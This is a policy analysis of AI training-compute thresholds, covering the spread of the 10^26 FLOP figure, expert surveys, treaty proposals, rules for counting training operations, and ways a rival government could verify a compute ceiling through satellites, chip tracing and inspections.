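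The history of 10^23 suggests what may happen to a fixed threshold over time. Only two models had passed it in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time of the law-journal article. Within about eight years, a level that once marked the field's most ambitious projects had become fairly ordinary.

### What the copying shows

The spread of 10^26 is evidence of its salience. Legislators in three states kept the number after its original authority had disappeared, even as they changed the duties, revenue tests and audits around it. Later legislators could have argued for 3 × 10^26 to allow for growth, but they seem to have found it easier to use the figure everyone already recognised, much as Schelling's negotiators settle on a point because nobody can suggest a more obvious one.

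But coordination was easy in this case. Each legislature could read the previous law, and none wanted a different number enough to fight for it. They also had a practical reason to match, since a company selling nationwide would rather comply with one definition than three. Policymakers with different aims chose different numbers. The EU knew the American figure and chose a tenth of it, and the Treasury did the same when it wanted to reach Chinese companies. Rivals could also end up a factor of ten apart, since friendly governments and two arms of one administration did.

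The state laws are also little evidence of whether any developer would stop at 10^26. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law lets a company meet its main disclosure duty with the documentation it normally releases alongside a model. Crossing the threshold therefore adds little to a developer's burden, and no legislature has yet asked a company to give up a model.

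Crowell & Moring point out that the three state laws cover any developer whose models users in those states can access, wherever the company is based. In principle, a Chinese laboratory with Californian users would have to file the same reports with California as an American one. But California would be regulating access to its own market, without any agreement from Beijing.

### What experts thought of compute thresholds

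Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked specialists about these rules in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published through Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They invited 379 people, mostly from an expert network run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and 166 took part in the autumn of 2024. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

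| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Companies that exceed a compute threshold should do further risk assessments | 0.97 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need more scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be defined in training compute | 0.28 |
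| There should be a single training-compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts surveyed disagreed most about the statement that some thresholds should be defined in training compute. Respondents from companies tended to reject using compute even to choose models for closer scrutiny, with a mean of −0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else.

Taken at face value, these answers count against a ceiling. The experts disliked using compute alone and disliked using it to decide that a training run is unacceptable, and a ceiling would do both. Yet the quality they valued most in any threshold was that outsiders could verify it, and verifiability is the main reason for rivals to consider a compute limit. Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation with 45 participants, of whom 25 called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and only three mentioned external verifiability as an advantage.

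The survey asked what thresholds for advanced AI should look like in general, not what would work between two governments that distrust each other. The results also can't show how Chinese specialists would answer, because nearly a third of respondents lived in the United States and the only other countries listed in the published breakdown are Britain, France and Canada.

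## Why proposed limits are powers of ten

No law yet forbids a training run, but several draft treaties and campaign plans would. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set compute limits. All the limits on training compute are powers of ten.

One of the four is the treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Another is *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), a plan to prevent human extinction from AI for at least twenty years. Its lead author, the campaigner Andrea Miotti, had already drafted a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute.

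The third comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) argues that whatever governments prohibit outright needs definitions "as crisp as possible". He works through a numerical example in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*.

The fourth is harder to classify. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments could build a "pause button" for large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list its limit as a strict 10^25 FLOP. But the earlier paper mentions 10^25 only as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals cite, and gives "higher scrutiny" as the consequence of crossing it, which sounds more like a reporting trigger than a ceiling.

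| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Lower level (FLOP) | What applies above the lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 draft | 10^24 | 10^21 | Safety rules, such as outside audits |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, as an example only | None | – |
| *A Narrow Path*, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licensing |
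| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | 10^25 | Registration |

The ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. Under Aguirre's limits, DeepSeek could have trained DeepSeek-V3 without telling anyone, and Meta would only have had to register Llama 3.1 405B. Under Scher and colleagues' limits, both runs would have been illegal. Miotti's name is on proposals at both ends of the range, two years apart.

Convention seems to explain why people propose powers of ten, but not which power they choose. Their agreement on powers of ten is weaker evidence than it looks, because these writers know each other's work. For instance, Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their enforcement mechanisms from MIRI's research. None of the proposals comes from a Chinese institution.

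Nobody in the table proposes 10^26 as a ceiling, although it is the most widely copied number in AI law. These writers could choose whatever level they thought safe or acceptable because they didn't need to match anyone else's limit, as the United States and China would.

### How MIRI arrived at 10^24

The most detailed defence of any of these numbers is MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. MIRI couldn't derive its number from scaling laws, partly because they assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake hard.

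MIRI chose a lower number for two other reasons. Frontier models already seemed close to having some dangerous abilities, including automating AI research. MIRI also expected a treaty to take a year or two to come into force, and by then developers would need less compute to build an equally capable model. It cites an estimate that the compute required falls about threefold each year.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that MIRI uses for comparison, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the compute required falls threefold each year, an equally capable model would take about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 4.4 × 10^23 after two. When the treaty began, a ceiling of 10^24 would therefore let developers build a model roughly as capable as DeepSeek-R1. That is the only power of ten in the range, but a ceiling of 6 × 10^23 would also allow such a model.

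One argument for a higher ceiling is that it would be harder to break with small groups of chips, but MIRI gave this little weight. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10^24 on 1,000. MIRI's treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100s (the successor to the A100) unmonitored. Such a cluster, running at full speed, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and about twenty to reach 10^25.

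The treaty's other two limits have more practical explanations. The 10^22 FLOP limit is high enough that hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident, since reaching it would take sixteen H100s about a week. The 10^23 limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it might stop people from improving them substantially.

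MIRI says it isn't tied to any of these numbers. Its reasons support a ceiling well below the frontier, and they don't rule out 5 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^24. The choice of exactly 10^24 comes as much from the habit of writing compute in powers of ten as from the argument about risk.

### What a round exponent is good for

Using powers of ten has some advantages for negotiators. Suppose both governments have accepted that the ceiling should be somewhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If they consider only powers of ten, they have four numbers to choose from, and dividing the range more finely would give them more.

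| Numbers allowed | Example | Candidates from 10^24 to 10^27 | Chance that two random choices match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of ten | 10^25 | 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Leading digit 1, 2 or 5 | 5 × 10^25 | 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Any two-digit figure | 3.7 × 10^25 | 271 | 1 in 271 |

Considering only powers of ten gives negotiators less to argue about and makes small concessions harder to ask for. If the ceiling were 1.3 × 10^26, a government might request 1.4 × 10^26, an increase of about 8% that would be awkward to refuse. It could make a similar request the next year, and nine increases of 8% would double the limit. A government defending 10^26 can refuse the first request because no other stopping place nearby is as obvious, which is also why Schelling's bargainer holds at 50 percent.

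Rounding a limit to a power of ten avoids implying more precision than anyone has. If nobody knows whether training becomes dangerous at 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP, there is no basis for insisting on 3.7 × 10^25 rather than 10^25. A single exponent is also easy for ministers and journalists to remember.

Proposed limits are powers of ten because people count in tens and researchers plot training compute on logarithmic charts whose gridlines are powers of ten, not because of any property of AI. Other numbers look round when the customary units are different. For example, MIRI chose 16 chips, rather than 10 or 100, as the size of the largest unmonitored cluster, and manufacturers commonly sell H100s in servers of eight.

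Arms-control negotiators have usually picked round numbers that are not powers of ten. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The START treaty of 1991 let each side deploy up to 6,000 warheads on up to 1,600 missiles and bombers. If the 1974 negotiators had used only powers of ten, their nearest options would have been 100 and 1,000 kilotons.

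Two treaties are a small sample, and Scher and colleagues chose them to show that states accept numerical caps, not to show which numbers states prefer. Still, the treaties suggest that negotiators who can talk for years don't need so short a list of candidates. The powers of ten in AI proposals may be meant only as rough sizes. In real talks, the two governments might settle on an exponent first and then negotiate the digit in front of it.

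### The distance to the next round number

The nearest numbers that stand out as much as 10^26 are ten times smaller and ten times larger, so moving from one to the next is a large concession. MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars. If cost rises in proportion to compute, a run of 10^26 costs about $100 million and a run of 10^27 about a billion. A government that moved from 10^27 to 10^26 would cut the largest training budget its companies could use by nine-tenths. It might refuse to move, even if it would have accepted a reduction by half.

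Each tenfold step is also large compared with the yearly growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. At that rate, the thousandfold difference between MIRI's ceiling and Aguirre's equals a little over four years of growth.

Arms-control talks can easily last longer than that. The START treaty followed nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to Scher and colleagues. Nine years of fivefold annual growth would multiply frontier compute by almost two million, or more than six powers of ten. Growth may well slow before then, since each power of ten costs ten times as much as the last. Still, if two governments started negotiating over a limit of 10^26, it could no longer restrain anyone by the time they signed.

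There is more than one way to split the difference between two proposed limits. If one side asks for 10^25 and the other for 10^27, the ordinary average is about 5 × 10^26, which is half the higher figure and fifty times the lower one. The midpoint of the exponents is 10^26, which seems fairer because it requires each side to move by a factor of ten, and it is also a round number.

If the opening bids are 10^24 and 10^27, however, the midpoint of the exponents is 25.5, which gives a limit of about 3.2 × 10^25 rather than a round number. The closest powers of ten, 10^25 and 10^26, are each nearer to one side's bid. The negotiators again have to choose between two unequal deals, and players in the focal-point experiments coordinated badly when they faced that kind of choice.

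If limits could also start with 2 or 5, each step would be a factor of 2 or 2.5, which is between five and seven months of growth at the current rate. Negotiators could then trade smaller concessions, but they would lose some protection against gradual increases, because a government that had conceded one doubling would find it harder to refuse another. For two governments that can talk but don't trust each other, the smaller steps are probably worth this loss during negotiations. Once they have a treaty, the wider spacing of powers of ten seems more useful, because it makes any proposal to loosen the limit conspicuous.

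### Other numbers that might stand out

Instead of a power of ten, the two governments could set the limit at the size of the largest training run to date, which each might also expect the other to notice. There can be only one record, and a ceiling at that level wouldn't require any company to reduce the size of its training runs. But nobody outside the companies can be sure what the record is, and a government could raise the ceiling by announcing a larger run that its rival might be unable to verify.

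A number already in law avoids this problem because anyone can read it. The best-known candidate is 10^26 because American state laws use it, though they use it to trigger reporting and not as a ceiling. Beijing might also object to adopting a number that looks American, while the European Union's 10^25 at least comes from a third party.

Equal limits are the most obvious way to divide the burden between the United States and China, much as most of Schelling's respondents split $100 into equal piles. But the respondents knew the total, while the two countries would still have to decide how high their common ceiling should be. Limits can also be unequal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave Britain and the United States the same battleship tonnage and Japan three-fifths as much. Unequal compute limits would also need a ratio, and there is no obvious one to use.

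The two governments could also freeze training at today's level. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their strategic ballistic missile launchers in the 1972 SALT I agreement. A freeze is attractive because the parties only need to agree on a date. However, satellites could count missile launchers, while a finished training run leaves nothing comparable for them to photograph.

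A freeze would also require the two countries to agree on whose level to use. If each stopped at its own largest known run, the American limit would be about 5 × 10^26 and the Chinese limit about 3.6 × 10^25, or about a fourteenth as much, using the estimates for Grok 4 and GLM-4-Plus. A common freeze at the higher level would let Chinese developers catch up in training compute while American developers could not increase theirs, and Washington might find that as hard to accept as Beijing would find a lower limit.

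Freezing training compute wouldn't stop models from improving. MIRI points out that stopping all progress in capabilities, perhaps to protect jobs, would require a ceiling low enough that no new model could surpass the existing ones. That ceiling would have to be well below the compute used in today's largest training runs.

These candidates tend to work better together. "The same ceiling for both countries, at a round number near the largest known run" combines several of them and leaves only two serious possibilities, 10^26 and 10^27. The largest known runs have already passed 10^26, but no known run has reached 10^27.

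### Two negotiators in separate rooms

Imagine an American and a Chinese negotiator who can't communicate. Each writes down one ceiling, and the treaty takes effect only if the numbers match. Both would rather have any ceiling from 10^24 to 10^27 than no treaty.

The American probably thinks of 10^26 first, because it's in the laws of three American states and in bills before Congress. She then has to guess what her Chinese counterpart will write. He has no Chinese compute threshold to choose instead, but he has presumably read the American laws, and he knows that she has too. He might consider 10^25, the number in European law, but he has less reason to expect her to write it. If they only care about matching, both should write 10^26.

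Now suppose the two negotiators also care which ceiling they get. The American would prefer 10^27 FLOP, because American companies have already trained models with more than 10^26. The Chinese negotiator's preference is harder to guess. A ceiling of 10^25 would hold back American companies most, but it would also ban training runs as large as some that Chinese companies have already carried out. At 10^27, Chinese developers could use almost 28 times as much compute as the largest known Chinese run, but American developers would lose very little.

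Suppose each negotiator writes 10^26 with a probability of 60%, roughly the rate at which people chose the Sears Tower once the payoffs were unequal. If one otherwise writes 10^27 and the other otherwise writes 10^25, they match only 36% of the time. If both otherwise write 10^27, they match 52% of the time. So even though 10^26 is the most recognisable number in AI policy, they would have about an even chance of a treaty at best.

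They would do better if they could talk. She could open with 10^27 and he with 10^25, and each could see that the other was willing to move. They would then have a second reason to choose 10^26, besides its familiarity, because each side would reach it by giving up exactly one power of ten.

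## Counting the operations in a training run

Even if the two negotiators settle on 10^26 operations, their treaty could fail if Washington and Beijing get different totals for the same training run. Whether either government would see the other's records is a separate problem, so we assume for now that both have everything: the chip logs, the code, the training data and the finished model.

### Two ways to reach a total

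The most detailed official counting rules are probably those in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The annex describes two methods. One starts from the model's design and multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass. For ordinary language models this comes to the 6 × N × D formula. The other starts from the hardware:

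C = chips × seconds × rated speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips actually achieve. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which have a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation, so the total is

370,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

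The formula would give the same answer only if the developer had used about 110 trillion training tokens, three times the largest token count in the Commission's other examples. It seems more likely that the chips ran well below half their rated speed, or spent some of those hours on work the formula leaves out. The two methods may therefore differ by a factor of three or more, even in an official example.

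Anyone with the chip logs can measure utilisation instead of assuming it, which should shrink that gap a lot. Some disagreement would remain because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. Recomputing all of them repeats the forward pass, which accounts for two of the formula's six operations, so the chips perform eight operations where the formula counts six. The Commission lets developers exclude recomputation. A treaty could count or exclude it, as long as both sides do the same.

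Once such details are settled, each method can be used to check the other. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss agreement between the two as one way to verify a developer's declared total.

### What belongs in the total

The harder disagreements are about which operations to count. The EU guidelines, California's SB 53 and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues differ on some of these choices and leave others open.

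| Choice | EU guidelines | SB 53 | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit operations | Each counts as one | No rule | Each counts as one |
| Integer operations | The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations | Count | Probably count |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data is public | No rule | No rule |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts, apparently as a separate run |
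| Discarded experiments | Don't count if only people learn from them | No rule | Large searches for the best settings count as training |
| Training the larger model behind a distilled one | Doesn't count | No rule | No rule |
| Fine-tuning by another company | Creates a new provider above a third of the original compute | Adds to the original total | A separate run with a lower limit |
| Margin of error | 30% | None stated | None stated |

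**Precision** could produce the largest difference in the count. Chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but coarser. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and newer chips can double the rate again at 4 bits. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.6 × 10^26 operations, all in 8-bit format. If each operation counts as one, the run is well over a limit of 10^26. If a government converts them into 16-bit equivalents, the total halves to 8 × 10^25 and the run is under the limit. For 4-bit training, the same conversion would divide the total by four.

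A one-sentence rule in the treaty can settle how to count operations of different precision. The EU counts them all equally. Scher and colleagues use the raw total or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Under their rule, developers can't lower their count by switching to lower-precision numbers, and a 32-bit operation would presumably count as two.

A limit can also cover integer operations with only a few extra words, which SB 53 copied from Biden's order. Developers currently do most training in floating point, though Heim and Koessler note that this could change. A ceiling on floating-point operations alone would give developers a good reason to switch to integer operations.

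**Synthetic data** is training material that an AI model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission wants the compute for all 100 counted, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. But the Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. That exemption is sensible for a reporting rule, but in a treaty it would let a company generate a large dataset, publish it and then train on it without counting the compute used to make it.

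It is also hard to assign the compute used to generate data to particular models. A laboratory may use one generated dataset for five models, or generate a lot of data that never enters a final training mixture. Counting all of the compute toward every model would overstate the lab's total, while dividing it among the models would let the lab reduce each model's count by training more of them.

SB 53 counts reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether that covers the model's attempts at a task or only the adjustments to its parameters. The difference matters because a model may make many attempts for each adjustment. The EU guidelines don't mention the attempts by name either, but their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, so the attempts should count. Developers may leave out the compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts.

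Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data doesn't optimise parameters, so it seems to fall outside the definition. They also don't say that successive runs on the same model count towards a single total. Read literally, their limits would let a developer pretrain a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then post-train it any number of times, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time.

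Inspectors might stop such evasion. Under the draft treaty, developers would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, along with all the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it. Either could refuse a run that looked like an evasion. The exact definition would then matter less, but the two countries would argue about whether the other's inspectors were acting in good faith instead of how to count operations.

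**Discarded runs** can use a lot of compute. A developer might train twenty trial models with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each to find the best settings, delete them all, and then train the final model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the EU guidelines the total is 8 × 10^25, because the trials contributed to the final model only through what the engineers learned from them. If a treaty also counted the trials, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26.

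**Distillation** means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The Commission's annex leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as counting that compute toward the smaller model, at least when deciding whether the smaller model is a general-purpose model. The Commission's rules are unusually detailed, so two rival governments working from vaguer ones could certainly reach conflicting interpretations too.

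A ceiling would solve part of this problem, because the larger model would also have to comply with it unless it already existed. For example, a developer could use Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, to teach a new model whose own training stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

Finally, **one company can fine-tune another's model**. Under the EU guidelines, the company doing the fine-tuning becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models the law presumes to pose systemic risk.

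That rule determines who has to do the paperwork, and it would work badly as a treaty's counting rule. If one company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another added 2.9 × 10^25, neither would have crossed 10^26, but the finished model would have used 1.19 × 10^26. SB 53 avoids this problem by adding the compute a developer uses to modify a model to the compute of the original run. The Commission does something similar when a developer merges several models into one, counting the compute used to train the combined parameters.

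### One run on both sides of the line

A developer might use 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 1.5 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data and 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning.

| What the count includes | Who would count this way | Total (FLOP) | Under 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Heim and Koessler | 8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | California, if synthetic data doesn't count | 9 × 10^25 | Yes |
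| All three | The EU | 1.05 × 10^26 | No |

If the developer published the synthetic data, the EU total would also fall to 9 × 10^25, bringing the run back under the limit without changing the model.

The margin of error makes the result even less certain. The European Commission accepts any method that a developer judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, partly because developers often have to estimate compute before training ends. For the run above, a developer could include all three parts, report 8.1 × 10^25 and still be within the margin, since 1.3 × 8.1 is about 10.5. To be sure a run stays below 10^26, a developer with an error of up to 30% must keep its estimate under about 7.7 × 10^25.

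Europe can leave some of these questions open because an authority can settle them later. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will base its enforcement on them and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the law means. The United States and China have no such court, so they would need to agree on written answers before the first disputed run.

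### How much the ambiguity matters

Heim and Koessler accept that estimates of risk, tests of capability and compute figures adjusted for better algorithms would track danger more closely than compute alone. They still prefer compute as an early filter because the alternatives are much harder to measure. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

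That argument is convincing, but it doesn't require a narrow count. Heim and Koessler preferred a narrow count partly because post-training used little compute, which is less true now. They also pointed out that the research linking compute to performance was based on pretraining, and that regulators would have to recalculate whenever somebody fine-tuned a model again. But if a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, a narrow count would miss half the total. A ceiling that ignored post-training would also encourage developers to shift work into it.

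Heim later helped Erben and colleagues write a broader definition. They recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's parameters, unless a specific exception applies. They also admit that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. When they wrote, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had published detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute, so they had to rely on limited data and informal conversations with companies' employees.

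For the example run, the lowest defensible report is about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, from a developer who counts only pretraining and underestimates by as much as the EU allows. The highest is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, from a developer who counts everything and overestimates. The highest is 2.4 times the lowest, so the ambiguity is perhaps a factor of two if both sides have already agreed on precision.

A factor of two is small beside the tenfold gap between 10^26 and 10^27, so nobody could reasonably confuse runs at those two levels. Heim and Koessler thought the exact counting method wasn't critical because training compute was growing about fourfold a year, a rate at which it doubles in six months. They are probably right for a reporting trigger, since a developer near the line can just file the report.

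Under a ceiling, though, developers would have a strong incentive to use as much of their allowance as possible. Many of the largest runs would end up just below 10^26 operations, where compliance would depend on the counting rules, and disputes could become routine.

The two governments could reduce the danger by agreeing to count operations broadly, with a written list of exceptions, and by allowing for error near the limit. With the EU's 30% margin, a reported total between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 could come from a run on either side of 10^26. A total in that range could lead to a joint recount, while anything higher would be treated as a breach. This would make the limit less clear, but an honest bookkeeping error would be less likely to end the treaty.

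## Whether a rival could see that the limit was crossed

The two governments could jointly recount a training run's compute only if both had the records, and each would start with only its own. Nobody can measure the run's total compute from outside the building, but a rival can look for the chips, their building and their electricity use, and then work out how many operations the site could have performed.

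### From operations to chips and days

An H100's rated speed is about 10^15 operations per second. If it achieves 40% of that during training, it performs 4 × 10^14, and ten thousand H100s together perform 4 × 10^18. The time they need to reach 10^26 is

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

The same sum gives the other entries below. The power figures assume about a kilowatt per chip, including its share of the server.

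| H100s | Power | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

If the ceiling is ten times lower, a tenth as many chips can exceed it in the same time. A state willing to wait ten months needs 10,000 H100s to cross 10^26 but only 100 to cross 10^24. A low ceiling such as MIRI's is therefore the hardest to police.

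These times are approximate. If the treaty counts every operation equally, a developer training in 8-bit arithmetic could reach each total in about half the time. Newer chips also perform more operations with the same electricity, so a 10-megawatt site can train faster each time its owner upgrades the chips.

### The smallest site a rival can find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite surveillance reliably finds data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power to run AI chips with the combined performance of 10,000 H100s (10,000 H100-equivalents). Below this size, which we can call the detection floor, undeclared sites quickly become harder to find.

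The main visible sign is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100s, the equipment resembles what hospitals and hotels have on their roofs, and a site with 100 has no distinctive cooling equipment.

Electricity records have the same problem, and a rival would need the local utility's cooperation to get them. Unlike most businesses, data centres use power at a steady rate day and night. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines have equally steady demand, and the United States alone has at least 137 of them.

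Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single study, in which Joshua Clymer built software to detect data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the sample doesn't show how well the software would detect sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than anyone has published. But even if they could detect every site down to 3 megawatts, a site just below that size could reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three months.

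The floor also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if it tried, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

### Chips without a known owner

Another approach is to trace the chips. According to Epoch AI figures reported by Koopmanschap and Barten, the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of them, or 78%. It had located the buildings for only 15%, although it was looking only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources.

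That leaves about 4.5 million chips. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million of these to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of them, leaving about a million. If those were all as fast as H100s and worked together, they could reach 10^26 operations in three days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a deal between the United States and China called Plan A, is more optimistic. It estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If the total is 20.2 million, the remaining 1.5% is about 300,000 chips, or thirty times the number in the smallest detectable site.

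The plan's answer to this problem, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast about it, is that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the declared ones. That may be true while the declared projects are still advancing. But under a fixed ceiling the declared projects have to stop, and a covert project only has to exceed the ceiling to get ahead of them.

Smuggling makes it especially hard for Washington to check a Chinese declaration. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. If Beijing joined a treaty and declared 300,000 fewer H100-equivalents than it had, its figure could still fall well within the American estimate.

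### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three jobs: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the compute ceiling falls.

Inspectors at a monitored site know where the chips are, and they can insist that the operator switch off the power if nothing else reassures them. New chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. According to the United Nations (2025), Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need.

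Someone searching for undeclared chips has neither of these advantages. But the search gets easier if the other two jobs go well, because the hidden stock can't grow once every new chip goes to a monitored site. Uncertainty would then be greatest at the start of the treaty, when each side has to decide whether to believe the other's first declaration.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because developers may be able to spread a training run over many smaller sites. They propose that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, all of which is possible with existing technology.

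### What inspectors could check at a declared site

A training ceiling leaves data centres legal, and the same chips can answer users' questions, train several small models or train one model that breaks the limit, so a rival couldn't establish a breach just by finding a data centre. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, China has about two million. Working together, they could perform 10^26 operations in a day and a half. Both countries would have far more than enough chips to break the limit, so each would need to know what the other was using them for.

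A rival could estimate a training run's compute only roughly from power use and other outside signs. The 150-kiloton limit in the 1974 nuclear test treaty posed a similar problem, because American analysts had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves. In the 1980s, Washington accused Moscow of likely violations based on estimates that many seismologists considered too high. The treaty didn't enter into force until 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to measure explosions.

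Cooperation can narrow this uncertainty. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips have done and inspectors verify enough of the record to show that the unexplained time is too short for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a declared site has 100,000 H100s. In a year they provide 876 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million of these, or 8%. Inspectors could therefore rule out such a run by accounting for a little more than 92% of the chips' time. To rule out a run of 10^24, they would have to account for more than 99.9%.

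Inspectors can check the register by re-running some of the recorded work and comparing the results. If a share f of the register is false and the inspectors test n randomly chosen parts, the chance that they catch at least one false part is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 8% of the register is false, 28 tests give inspectors a 90% chance of catching the operator. If only 0.08% is false, as it would be for a run of 10^24 operations, they would need about 2,900 tests for the same chance. Both figures assume that the parts of the register are equal in size and that re-running a false part always exposes it. A low limit therefore makes verification harder even at declared sites, where inspectors know the location of every chip.

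The re-running has to happen somewhere both sides trust not to leak secrets or fake results. Scher and Thiergart call for a mutually trusted data centre, which they admit would be hard to achieve. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes an alternative in which devices called network taps would copy the data passing between chips, the operator would commit to a record of it, and random samples would be re-run in rooms with no outside connection. This design doesn't require any chips that both sides trust.

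The equipment may be fairly cheap. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) estimates that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the data centre's upfront cost, though taps on the much heavier traffic inside would be harder to build. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of all of Plan A's verification hardware at 0.1% to 1% of the cost of a new data centre.

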